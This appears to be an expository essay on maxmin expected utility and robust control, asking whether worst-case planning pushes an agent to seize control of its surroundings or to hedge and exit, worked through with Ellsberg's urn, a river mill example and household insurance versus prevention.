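# Does planning for the worst case reward taking control? Maxmin agents, robust control and the imagined opponent

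## The worst-case agent and its imagined opponent

Maxmin expected utility is a decision rule for an agent that cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Economists use it to describe cautious investors and consumers, and statisticians use it to choose between procedures. Engineers use a closely related method, robust control, to design decision rules that perform acceptably under every model near a reference model. A maxmin agent considers several probability models. For each action, it calculates the average payoff under the model least favourable to that action, then picks the action with the highest figure.

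In symbols, let $A$ be the actions open to the agent, $u$ its payoff, and $M$ its model set, meaning the probability models that it takes seriously and does not weight against one another. The agent solves

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{m \in M}\ \mathbb{E}_m[u(a)].$$

The inner minimum is the guaranteed value of an action, which is its expected payoff under the worst model in the set. A best-guess agent instead holds a single model and maximizes expected payoff under it, so the two agents coincide when $M$ contains only that model. The maxmin agent is averse to ambiguity, which is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, but the formula does not make it averse to ordinary risk. If payoff is money, a toss of a fair coin for 100 dollars is worth 50 dollars to both agents.

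The rule came from the statistician Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s. He wanted a way to choose a procedure when the experimenter had no prior probabilities, and he proposed minimizing the largest expected loss, which is the same as maximizing the smallest expected payoff. Wald defended this only as reasonable. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule a firmer basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in 1989. They listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks options by minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The preferences also determine that set uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between everything. The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent then combined this theory with robust control. Their decision maker starts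 with one model, suspects that it is slightly wrong, and wants decisions that still work well if it is.

### A game against nobody

Wald noticed in 1945 that his problem had the same form as a two-person zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The players are the statistician and Nature, which later writers call "malevolent nature", "perverse nature" or, after Murphy's law, "Murphy". This opponent is imaginary, a way of interpreting the minimum in the formula.

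The order of moves matters. In the account that Sniedovich gives in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule, the agent moves first by committing to a plan, and the opponent then picks whatever is worst for that plan. One of its examples has two plans and two possible states of the world:

| Plan | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
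| B | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes A, and the opponent replies with state 1. If state 1 had been fixed whatever the agent chose, B would have given twice the payoff. A is the better choice only because the opponent would have answered B with state 2. So the pair of moves is not an equilibrium, and Sniedovich stresses that a maxmin solution need not be one.

Suppose instead that the agent can randomize, and plays A with probability three quarters and B with probability one quarter. Its expected payoff is then 2.5 in either state, and an opponent who knows these probabilities but not which action was drawn cannot push it lower. The order of moves also stops mattering, because an opponent who moved first could hold every plan to 2.5 by making the two states equally likely. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives the general result that when such a game has an equilibrium,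 the opponent's mixture is a "least favorable" prior, and the maxmin plan is also a best reply to it. In any one problem of this kind, then, a maxmin agent can look like a best-guess agent with pessimistic beliefs. But those beliefs fit only that problem, because the least favorable prior generally changes with the payoffs.

Sniedovich also concludes that, because the agent moves first, the list of states from which the opponent picks may depend on the agent's plan. A plan can therefore raise its guaranteed value either by producing better outcomes in the bad states or by removing some of them from the list.

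### How far the opponent can go

An opponent without limits leads the maxmin agent to absurd decisions. Sniedovich gives a table of four options and ten scenarios in which one option always yields 3, while the other three average about 450 but have worst cases of 0, 1 and 2. The maxmin agent chooses the first option because its worst case is the best of the four. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) criticizes Wald's original rule in the same way, as extremely pessimistic in every situation, because under it Nature responds to the chosen action by putting all its probability on the worst outcome.

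The cure is to restrain the opponent, and there are two standard ways of doing it. Both appear side by side in the work of Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*. Each starts from a reference model and measures how far another model $q$ lies from it by relative entropy, $R(q)$, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two. Relative entropy is small when it would take a great deal of data to tell the models apart. The first method fences the opponent in:

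$$\max_{a}\ \min_{q:\,R(q)\le \eta}\ \mathbb{E}_q[u(a)].$$

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a particular model set, a ball of radius $\eta$ around the reference model. The second method lets the opponent go anywhere at a price:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{q}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[u(a)] + \theta R(q)\big\}.$$

A low $\theta$ penalizes distortion only lightly and makes the agent very cautious, while a very high $\theta$ makes it act like the best-guess agent. Hansen and colleagues show that $\theta$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that limits distortion to $\eta$, so the two games lead to the same decisions for corresponding values of $\theta$ and $\eta$.

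QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on Hansen and Sargent's consumption model, derives the solution to the penalty version when payoffs follow a normal distribution. If a plan has mean payoff $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ under the reference model, the opponent lowers the mean by $s^2/\theta$ and the agent values the plan at $\mu - s^2/(2\theta)$. The opponent does the most damage where the plan is most sensitive to what the opponent can distort. With $\theta = 2$, for example, a plan with mean 10 and variance 4 is worth 9, and a steadier plan with mean 9.5 and variance 1 is worth 9.25, so the agent gives up half a point of average payoff for the steadier plan.

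Relative entropy also prevents the opponent, over any finite stretch of time, from making something happen that the reference model treats as impossible. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, the opponent can change the drift of a process but not its volatility. An agent that plans against this opponent guards against errors in the world it already models, but not against possibilities it never considered. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not help choose the size of the ball, because it derives the set of probability distributions from a person's preferences. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose using detection error probabilities to guide the choice. These are roughly the chance that a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong model when choosing between the reference model and the worst-case one.

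### Ellsberg's urn and Raiffa's coin

The standard illustration of ambiguity comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes two urns of 100 balls each. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins 100 dollars. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No single probability fits those answers, because they treat red and black in the unknown urn as each less likely than one half, while the two probabilities must add up to one.

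This pattern is routine for a maxmin agent. Suppose its model set contains every composition of the unknown urn from 40 to 60 red balls. If the agent bets on red, the imagined opponent puts in 40 red balls, and if it bets on black, the opponent puts in 60. The guaranteed value is 40 dollars for either bet, compared with 50 dollars for either bet on the known urn.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied in the same year with a coin. Toss it, bet on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads, and bet on black if it lands tails. If the urn's share of red balls is $p$, the chance of winning is

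$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. The guaranteed value of the unknown urn climbs from 40 dollars to 50. The urn is the same as before, the agent has learned nothing about it, and the model set still runs from 40 to 60. All that has gone is the link between the urn's contents and the agent's prospects. Ellsberg had seen this coming: a footnote in his article concedes that people free to choose the colour by flipping a coin might answer differently.

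The trick works only if the opponent cannot see the coin land before filling the urn and the agent sticks to the result. Once the coin has come up heads, the agent faces a plain bet on red, worth 40 again, so it would like to toss again, and so on without end. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how much this matters. They gave the known urn 49 winning balls out of 100, so that the coin was strictly better, and showed some subjects short videos explaining the arguments. When the coin was an explicit option, carried out by a third party after the draw, 37 per cent of subjects who saw no video still bet on the known urn, compared with 23 per cent of those who watched two. When subjects had to imagine the toss, the share was 45 per cent without the videos and 58 per cent with them. The groups were small, with 54 to 60 people each, and the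 researchers decided to compare the two settings only after seeing the data. Still, the gap between the settings after the videos is wide, and the researchers plausibly suggest that some people want the hedge but cannot commit to it.

Raiffa meant the coin as an objection to Ellsberg's majority, but a taste for this kind of mixing is built into the maxmin rule. The central axiom of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which they call uncertainty aversion, concerns two options $f$ and $g$ that a person likes equally. It requires that any mixture of the two be at least as good as either:

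$$f \sim g \ \Rightarrow\ \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g \succsim f \quad \text{for } 0<\alpha<1.$$

If $f$ is the bet on red, $g$ is the bet on black and $\alpha$ is one half, the axiom describes someone who welcomes using the coin to choose between the bets. A best-guess agent would be indifferent to the coin, because under a single probability model a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that the usual independence axiom, which implies that indifference, does not account for hedging. They keep it only for mixtures with a constant option, which provide no hedge. A preference for hedging is therefore one of the premises from which they derive the maxmin formula.

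The urn also gives a first measure of what control is worth. Suppose the agent can bet only on the unknown urn, and someone offers, for a fee, to refill it with 50 red and 50 black balls. Without a coin, the maxmin agent would pay up to 10 dollars for this, while a best-guess agent who thinks the urn is balanced would pay nothing. With a coin, the maxmin agent would pay nothing either. If the offer were instead to fill the urn with 100 red balls, the best-guess agent would pay up to 50 dollars and the maxmin agent up to 60, or 50 with the coin. A free hedge therefore removes the extra 10 dollars that ambiguity adds to the price of control and leaves the 50 that the best-guess agent would also pay, though free and perfect hedges are rare outside laboratories.

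### Acting as if opposed

The theory's founders mostly claimed only that a maxmin agent acts as if it had an opponent, not that it believes it has one. Wald granted that one can hardly attribute to Nature a wish to maximize anybody's losses. The abstract of Ellsberg's article describes people who lean towards the worst outcomes "without actually expecting the worst". Hansen and colleagues use the malevolent second player as a computing aid that probes a candidate decision rule for weak points, and so puts a lower bound on how the rule will perform.

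Behaviour alone often can't distinguish the two. According to *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004), the same robust decision rule fits someone playing against a perverse nature, someone with a single distorted belief, and someone who trusts the model but has an extra dislike of risk. QuantEcon's lecture gives an example from household saving. Over a range of parameters, a somewhat impatient consumer who fears that the income model is wrong consumes and invests exactly like a more patient consumer who trusts it.

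Someone who believes in a real adversary has reason to hide plans, threaten, bargain or strike first. An agent that only computes a minimum has no such reason, because its opponent is imaginary. But the agent may also be unsure how other people will behave. It then takes the minimum over what a neighbour might do, and plans around the most harmful behaviour in its model set, however friendly the neighbour actually is.

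### Control or shelter

A maxmin agent may try to control its surroundings, which here means spending resources to limit how the world or other agents can affect its payoff. The agent gives no weight to possible good luck. If a neighbour has ten possible courses of action and nine would help, a best-guess agent counts the help, while a maxmin agent considers only the tenth. Taking away the neighbour's freedom to act therefore does not lower the payoff the maxmin agent can guarantee, and may raise it a great deal. States reason this way about their rivals in a security dilemma, where the steps one party takes to be safer make others less safe. The argument applies to nearly any goal, since a goal is easier to guarantee when fewer things can interfere with it.

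An example from Sniedovich's tutorial shows how strongly maxmin can favor spending on protection. The owner of a public facility can choose among five levels of protection against natural disasters, costing from nothing to 12 million dollars. The worst-case total for construction and damage ranges from 16 million with no protection to 12 million with the most expensive project, so the maxmin owner builds that project. A best-guess owner who thought the five scenarios equally likely would spend 1 million on the low level of protection and expect a total of 6 million.

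The rival answer is that the agent will mainly try to make its payoff depend less on the unknown, by insuring, hedging, withdrawing or deferring to someone else, while leaving the world as it is. The formula takes the minimum of the agent's own payoff across models, so the imagined opponent cannot lower the payoff of a plan that pays the same under every model. Raiffa's coin is such a plan, and the axiom behind the rule is a preference for plans like it. On this view, the pessimism that was supposed to favour control also counts against it, because the results of control are uncertain too. The agent doesn't know whether a wall will hold, or how the neighbours will respond to losing their freedom of action, and the opponent picks the worst answer. Sniedovich describes the conservatism of maxmin as an insurance premium. The worried consumer in QuantEcon's lecture, for example, saves more and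 leaves the source of the income alone.

When both kinds of protection are available, the first answer predicts that the agent will choose control as the model set grows, and the second predicts that it will choose hedges and exits. Testing either prediction requires a comparison with the best-guess agent, because control is often worthwhile even for an agent with no aversion to ambiguity.

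## A mill on a shared river: carrying on, leaving or buying the sluice

An invented example shows how much the choice between control and shelter depends on the agent's other options. A water mill earns $10q$ a year, where $q$ is the river's average flow. The miller's best guess for $q$ is 0.6, but the model set includes every average from 0.2 to 0.9. A neighbour upstream owns a sluice, a gate that regulates the flow. The miller can buy it for a price $c$, which would raise the best guess to 0.85 and narrow the range to 0.8–0.9.

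Suppose first that the only alternative to buying the sluice is to carry on as before. A best-guess miller compares $8.5-c$ with 6 and would pay up to 2.5 for the sluice. A maxmin miller, who plans for a dry river, compares $8-c$ with 2 and would pay up to 6, more than twice as much.

The miller may also have the option of leaving for a job in town that pays 5 whatever the river does. This makes no difference to the best-guess miller, who values carrying on at 6 and would still pay up to 2.5 for the sluice. The maxmin miller prefers the job to carrying on, which guarantees only 2. The sluice now has to be better than the job, so the most this miller would pay for it falls from 6 to 3. If the job pays 6.5, both millers would rather leave than carry on. The best-guess miller would then pay up to 2 for the sluice, and the maxmin miller only 1.5.

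| Safe job in town | Best alternative, best guess | Best alternative, guaranteed | Best-guess miller pays up to | Maxmin miller pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (carry on) | 2 (carry on) | 2.5 | 6 |
| Pays 5 | 6 (carry on) | 5 (leave) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Pays 5.5 | 6 (carry on) | 5.5 (leave) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pays 6.5 | 6.5 (leave) | 6.5 (leave) | 2 | 1.5 |

The order reverses when the job pays more than 5.5. If it pays between 6 and 8, both millers compare buying the sluice with taking the job, and the maxmin miller's limit is 0.5 lower because the flow might be 0.8 instead of 0.85 even with the sluice.

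### Comparing the losses

The same arithmetic works for any agent whose best-guess model belongs to its model set. Write $B(a)$ for the expected payoff of an action under the best guess and $G(a)$ for its guaranteed value. Let $K$ be control, valued before its price, and let the maxima run over everything else the agent could do. The most that each agent will pay for control is

$$p_B = B(K) - \max_a B(a), \qquad p_G = G(K) - \max_a G(a),$$

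or nothing, if the figure is negative. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$p_G - p_B = \big[\max_a B(a) - \max_a G(a)\big] - \big[B(K) - G(K)\big].$$

So worst-case concern raises the price paid for control exactly when switching from best-guess to guaranteed values lowers the value of the best alternative by more than it lowers the value of control. The best alternative can be a different action under each valuation. With no job on offer, the best alternative falls by 4, from 6 to 2, while the sluice falls by 0.5, so the maxmin miller pays 3.5 more. With a job worth 5, the best alternative falls by only 1, because the miller can switch from carrying on at 6 to leaving at 5. With a job worth 6.5, the best alternative doesn't fall, so the maxmin miller pays 0.5 less.

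The derivation assumes that a sure price of $c$ lowers both valuations by $c$. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, call this property constant additivity. It follows from the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler kept for mixtures with a constant option. The property holds for money only if the miller values each extra dollar equally, so a separate calculation would be needed if the purchase could bankrupt the miller.

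A higher limit changes what the miller does only if the asking price falls between the two limits. At a price of 1, both millers buy the sluice in every row of the table. At a price of 4 with no job available, only the maxmin miller buys. At a price of 1.75 with the job at 6.5, the best-guess miller buys the sluice and the maxmin miller moves to town.

*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) defines the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable optimally. This is the best-guess agent's limit when control is ideal. A wizard who could hold the river at 0.9 would be worth 3 to the best-guess miller and 7 to the maxmin miller if neither could leave, and 2.5 to both if they could leave for a job paying 6.5. With control this good, the guaranteed payoff equals the best-guess payoff, so the maxmin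 agent never pays less for it than the best-guess agent does. The reversal, in which the maxmin agent pays less, requires control that leaves some doubt and an alternative that leaves less.

### More worry, higher stakes

The price of control rises steadily with the size of the model set if the miller has no exit, but with an exit it can rise and then fall. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, use a model set with an adjustable size, in which an action's guaranteed value is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times its best-guess payoff plus $\varepsilon$ times its worst payoff. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the best-guess miller, and setting it to 1 gives the maxmin miller of the table. In between, carrying on is worth $6-4\varepsilon$ and the sluice is worth $8.5-0.5\varepsilon$.

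With the job at 5, the most the miller would pay for the sluice rises from 2.5 to 3.375 as $\varepsilon$ goes from 0 to 0.25. Beyond that point, the miller compares the sluice with the job instead of with carrying on. More worry then lowers only the sluice's value, so the limit falls back to 3, and a moderately worried miller would pay the most for control.

Higher stakes have a similar effect. Suppose the miller borrows to enlarge the mill, which then earns $20q-6$. Carrying on is still worth 6 at the best guess, but only $-2$ at worst. Buying the sluice would now bring 11 at the best guess and 10 at worst. Both millers will pay more for it because water has become more valuable, but with the job still worth 5, each will now pay at most 5. If the mill is enlarged again, to earn $30q-12$, the best-guess miller will pay up to 7.5 and the maxmin miller up to 7. The maxmin miller's limit is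 now lower because the gap between the sluice's best-guess and worst-case values grows with the stakes, while the value of the job stays the same.

Whitmeyer (2025) proves a more general result in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*. If all the actions on a menu become more sensitive to the unknown state, in a sense the theorem makes precise, a risk-averse person moves towards the less exposed action, whatever their beliefs. The result extends to many preferences outside expected utility. In the mill's case, the job is the least exposed action, followed by the sluice and then carrying on, so higher stakes push a cautious miller from carrying on towards the sluice, and from the sluice towards the job.

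### When the exit is uncertain too

The example has so far assumed that the job in town is perfectly safe. Most of the case for taking control returns if the job is uncertain. If the miller's best guess is that it pays 6.5, but it might pay only 3, the best-guess miller still offers up to 2 for the sluice. The maxmin miller compares a guaranteed 8 with the sluice to a guaranteed 3 without it, and offers up to 5.

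Miao and Wang work out the corresponding result for a firm deciding when to close. Each period the firm sees its revenue $x$, pays a fixed cost $k$, and may leave for an outside value $\gamma$. It closes when revenue falls below a threshold $x^*$ that satisfies

$$(1-\beta)\gamma = x^* - k + \beta(1-\varepsilon)\int_{x^*}^{b}(x-x^*)\,d\mu.$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, $\mu$ the best-guess distribution of revenue and $b$ its highest possible value. The left side is what leaving is worth per period. The right side adds today's profit to the value of waiting for better times. Doubt about the business, $\varepsilon$, reduces only the waiting term, so the threshold rises and the firm leaves sooner. At $\varepsilon = 1$ waiting has no value, and the firm compares today's profit with the outside value. If the firm also doubts the outside value, the left side shrinks and the firm stays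 longer. When both doubts grow, the timing depends on which one reduces its side more. This model has no equivalent of the sluice, but as in the mill example, doubt makes the option that loses more in the worst case less attractive relative to the other.

Job search gives some evidence from behaviour. Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, showed that a worker who becomes less confident about the distribution of wages accepts a lower offer, whereas a worker who faces a riskier but known distribution holds out for a higher one. Okudaira and Sasaki (2011) tested this in a laboratory and found that people did stop searching sooner when they did not know the distribution. The effect was notable among risk-averse subjects and absent among the others. This supports the idea that uncertainty makes a sure exit more attractive, at least for cautious people. The experiment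 can't show how they would choose between leaving and taking control, because searchers could only accept an offer or wait for another.

The timing of the exit also matters. So far the miller has had to choose the job before seeing the river. Suppose instead that the job, worth 5, stays open until the flow is clear, and that the best-guess miller thinks flows of 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely. Carrying on then brings 9 in a wet year, and in a dry year the miller takes the job and gets 5. The average is 7, so the most the best-guess miller would pay for the sluice falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The maxmin miller plans for a flow of 0.2, expects to take the job in town, and would still pay up to 3. The gap between the two limits is therefore 1.5, compared with 0.5 when the miller had to choose in advance and 3.5 when there was no job to leave for.

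Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, study fallbacks of this later kind, such as bankruptcy or divorce. They prove that gaining one always makes an expected-utility maximizer less risk-averse, and that an outside option could explain any observed fall in risk aversion. Adam Smith had already noticed that people enter ventures they would otherwise avoid when their liability is limited. The theorem applies to the best-guess miller, who finds the unprotected river more attractive if leaving remains possible, but not to the maxmin miller, who gives no weight to the wet years.

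### The neighbour digs a canal

Buying the sluice takes something away from the neighbour, who might respond by digging a canal that draws off water below the gate. Suppose the flow after the sale could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. A best-guess miller who thinks the canal unlikely and keeps an estimate of 0.85 will still pay up to 2.5. For the maxmin miller, the purchase now guarantees only $5-c$, which is worse than the job at 5 for any positive price, however small the chance that the neighbour will dig.

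A maxmin miller with nowhere else to go would still pay up to 3 for the sluice, because it raises the guaranteed payoff from 2 to 5. The guarantee from control is now 3.5 below the best guess, a slightly smaller gap than the 4 for carrying on but far larger than the 1 for the alternatives when the job is available. So a hostile reaction makes control worthless only to an agent that can leave.

The canal is a threat only if the miller buys the sluice, because a neighbour who keeps the sluice has no need of a canal. The purchase therefore removes some bad possibilities but adds another. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the problem with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. Their calculation of the value of control is valid only for a direct intervention, one that affects everything else solely through the variable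 it targets. A purchase that also provokes the neighbour is not direct. The miller could try to make it direct by also paying the neighbour for a binding promise not to dig. The sluice and the promise together would then be worth up to 3 to the maxmin miller with the job at 5, as the sluice alone was before. States can seldom buy such reliable promises from their rivals.

### Why control and exit are the same kind of act

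The theory treats buying the sluice and taking the job in town alike, although it is natural to say that the first shrinks the miller's uncertainty and the second escapes it. Shachter and Heckerman follow the statistician Leonard Savage in separating acts, which the agent chooses, from states of the world, which it cannot influence, and consequences, which depend on both. Since the sluice can alter the flow at the mill, that flow is a consequence. The states are facts such as the rainfall, the soundness of the gate and the neighbour's temper, and the miller is just as unsure about them after buying the sluice as before. Buying it therefore leaves the model set unchanged but changes how much the miller's payoff varies from one model to another, as moving to town also does.

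Ghirardato and colleagues call an option "crisp" if it is useless for hedging any other option, and they prove that an option is crisp exactly when its expected payoff is the same under every model in the set. The job at 5 is crisp. A job whose pay depended on a fair coin would also be crisp, since all the models agree about the coin, and so would a sluice that held the flow at exactly 0.8. If a crisp form of control and a crisp exit have the same expected payoff after costs, the maxmin agent is indifferent between them. The mill's sluice is nearly crisp, with a payoff between 8 and 9, while the payoff from carrying on ranges from 2 to 9.

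Under the standard definition, used in both Ghirardato and colleagues and *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), one agent is more ambiguity-averse than another if it prefers a constant option to an uncertain one whenever the other agent does. So if the best-guess miller would rather take the safe job than buy the sluice, the maxmin miller would too. The reverse does not hold, since at a price of 1.75 the maxmin miller preferred the job and the best-guess miller did not. But the job has this advantage only because it is constant, and a perfectly reliable sluice would share it, so ambiguity aversion alone does not predict a preference for leaving or owning as such.

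Control and exit therefore differ in price, reliability and their effect on other people. Exit costs the miller whatever income the river would have brought in good years, and the sluice costs $c$. Either may fail to work as expected. Other people's losses enter the formula only if they lower the agent's own payoff. If the neighbour's fields dry out and the neighbour does nothing about it, neither the maxmin miller's calculation nor the best-guess miller's changes.

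The owners of textile mills on the Merrimack River faced a version of this choice in the nineteenth century. Their mills at Lowell and Lawrence, Massachusetts, depended on lakes in New Hampshire. The Lawrence History Center writes that the owners felt they "could not take a chance with the supply of water" and set up a company to buy the land and water rights upstream. According to the New England Historical Society's *The Winnipesaukee Water War and the 1859 Fight for NH Property Rights*, the company gained control of 103 square miles of lakes and other waters between 1845 and 1856. It held water back in winter and spring and released it in summer, when the river usually ran low.

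The neighbours did react, because high water flooded farms and low water stranded timber and stopped local mills. In September 1859 about 50 men attacked the company's main dam with axes and iron bars. They failed to destroy it, and the company won in court and kept control of the lakes for decades. A worst-case planner would have treated the riot as a serious threat to the water supply, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

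More water in summer also raised the output the owners could expect, so best-guess planners would have had reason to buy the lakes too, and the purchases don't prove that the owners were planning for the worst case. Steam later let the mills depend less on the river without moving. The Suffolk Mills in Lowell had a steam engine by 1860, and by 1875, according to the National Park Service's *Water Power in the Mills*, the city's mills were using more steam power than waterpower.

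## A householder who does not know the odds of loss: insurance or prevention

Unlike the miller, who did not know how much water would come, a householder who fears a fire or a burglary may know roughly what it would cost but not how likely it is. Besides buying a policy, such a person can make the loss smaller if it happens, which Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called self-insurance in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, or make it less likely, which they called self-protection. In *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics that followed, Courbage, Rey and Treich give sprinklers and seat belts as examples of self-insurance, and stronger doors and window bars as examples of self-protection. Good brakes do both, because they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

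Self-insurance resembles avoiding exposure. If a fire would do little damage to a house, the house is worth much the same whether fires are common or rare, so its owner has less need to know the odds. Self-protection resembles taking control, because bars on the windows limit what burglars can do.

The match is loose, though. A family that moves off a flood plain lowers the probability of a flooded living room to zero, which counts as self-protection although the family has only withdrawn. A householder who makes the neighbour keep less petrol in the shed reduces the size of any fire, which counts as self-insurance although it restricts the neighbour. Even a policy from an insurer that might go bankrupt is formally self-protection, because it reduces but does not eliminate the probability of bearing the full loss.

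### What a maxmin householder would pay

Suppose a householder values each dollar equally and could lose 100 dollars. The model set contains every probability of loss from 0.1 to 0.3, with a best guess of 0.2. A best-guess householder expects to lose 20 dollars, while a maxmin householder plans for an expected loss of 30 dollars.

| Offer | Expected loss left, best guess | Expected loss left, worst case | Best-guess householder pays up to | Maxmin householder pays up to |
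|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| A flat cut of 0.05 in the probability | 15 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| A sure halving of the probability | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| A sure halving of the loss | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| A cut in the probability of anything from 0 to 50 per cent (best guess 25) | 15 | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The flat cut might come from replacing a heater known to start a fire in one year out of twenty, which leaves the householder's uncertainty about other causes of fire unchanged. An alarm that stops half of all fires, whatever their cause, halves the probability of fire, so it helps most where fires are most common. The last offer is an untested device.

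As with the mill, the gap between the best guess and the worst case is what matters. With no remedy, the gap is 10 dollars. Full insurance reduces it to zero, the flat cut leaves it at 10, the alarm reduces it to 5, and the untested device increases it to 15.

Halving the loss and halving the probability have the same value in every column, so for someone who values each dollar equally, it makes no difference whether a remedy is self-insurance or self-protection. Its value depends on how much it helps when the odds are bad. A sprinkler that might fail completely is worth as little to the maxmin householder as an alarm that might. Courbage and colleagues report a similar finding by Briys and others in 1991 for people who dislike risk but know the odds. Their worst outcome is a fire in which the sprinkler fails, because they also lose the money they spent on it. A more risk-averse person may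 therefore spend less on sprinklers to make that outcome less bad.

### Weighting the bad odds more heavily

Most people do not value each dollar equally, because money matters more to them after a loss. Two papers worked out what ambiguity aversion does to insurance and prevention in that case: Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, and Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*. Both use the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005. Unlike a maxmin agent, a householder in this model attaches a weight to each candidate probability of loss. The householder works out expected utility $U(\theta)$ under each model $\theta$ and then ranks options by

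$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\phi(U(\theta))\big], \qquad U(\theta)=p(\theta)\,u(w-L)+(1-p(\theta))\,u(w),$$

where $w$ is wealth, $L$ is the loss and $u$ is the utility of money. If $\phi$ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, and the householder is a best-guess agent. If $\phi$ is concave, bad models count for more than good ones. As the aversion grows without limit, the rule turns into maxmin over all the models that have some weight.

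Alary and colleagues show that, for small purchases of insurance, an ambiguity-averse householder behaves like a best-guess householder who has replaced the average probability with a distorted one:

$$\hat p=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(\theta)\,\phi'(U(\theta))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\phi'(U(\theta))\big]}.$$

Expected utility is lower when a loss is more likely, and the slope $\phi'$ is steeper at lower expected utility, so $\hat p$ lies above the average probability of loss. If loss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 have equal weight and the slope is three times as steep at 0.3, then $\hat p$ is 0.25, while the average is 0.2. For the maxmin householder, $\hat p$ is 0.3.

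A higher $\hat p$ makes money that arrives after a loss more valuable, so ambiguity aversion raises the demand for self-insurance. For a small flat cut in the probability of loss, the most the householder will pay, per unit of probability, is

$$\frac{u(w)-u(w-L)}{\hat p\,u'(w-L)+(1-\hat p)\,u'(w)}.$$

The numerator is the utility gained by escaping the loss, which does not depend on $\hat p$. The denominator is the utility given up by spending a dollar. A householder pays for locks whether or not a burglar gets in, and misses the money more if one does. Putting more weight on the bad odds therefore raises the utility given up per dollar without raising the benefit of the locks, so the householder will pay less for them.

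This example shows how large these effects are for a householder with logarithmic utility and wealth of $200 who could lose $100. The prices below are in dollars and hold for small purchases.

| Small purchase | Best guess, 0.2 | Ambiguity-averse, 0.25 | Maxmin, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more dollar if the loss occurs | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| One percentage point off every candidate probability | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
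| 5 per cent off every candidate probability | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.60 |

The price of the flat cut falls by only 8 per cent from the best-guess column to the maxmin column, while the price of the proportional cut rises by 38 per cent. If ambiguity aversion discourages flat cuts, the effect is weak.

The effect of ambiguity aversion can even reverse when the loss is death. Courbage and colleagues report Treich's 2010 result that ambiguity aversion raises the amount people will pay to lower their risk of dying, provided that an extra dollar is worth more to them alive than dead. Ambiguity-averse people give more weight to the possibility of dying, in which case the money would be worth less to them, so they mind spending it less.

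### Two results from one conference session

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, recalls that the papers by Snow and by Alary and colleagues were presented in the same session of a Singapore conference in 2010. Snow had found that greater ambiguity aversion raises self-protection, and Alary and colleagues had identified a condition under which it has the opposite effect. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of prevention.

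Alary and colleagues prove a lemma that covers both insurance and prevention. Ambiguity aversion raises effort above the level a best-guess householder would choose if, at that level, a little more effort is worth most under the models in which the householder is worst off. It lowers effort if a little more is worth least under those models.

Snow assumed two outcomes, loss and no loss, and a loss probability of the form $\theta p(e)$, so that effort $e$ reduces every candidate probability in the same proportion. The value of a little more effort is then $\theta K-u'(w-e)$, where $K$ combines the benefit of a less likely loss with the extra pain of having spent $e$ if the loss happens anyway. At the best-guess optimum, this value averages zero across the models. Since $u'$ is positive, $K$ must be positive, so effort is worth more when $\theta$ is high. An ambiguity-averse householder gives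 the high-$\theta$ models extra weight and therefore makes more effort.

Alary and colleagues get the opposite result for effort that lowers every candidate probability by the same amount, provided three conditions hold. All the ambiguity must concern the probability of one bad outcome, the householder must become less risk-averse as wealth rises, and wealth after the bad outcome must be low enough. Any loss meets the last condition if the only other outcome is no loss.

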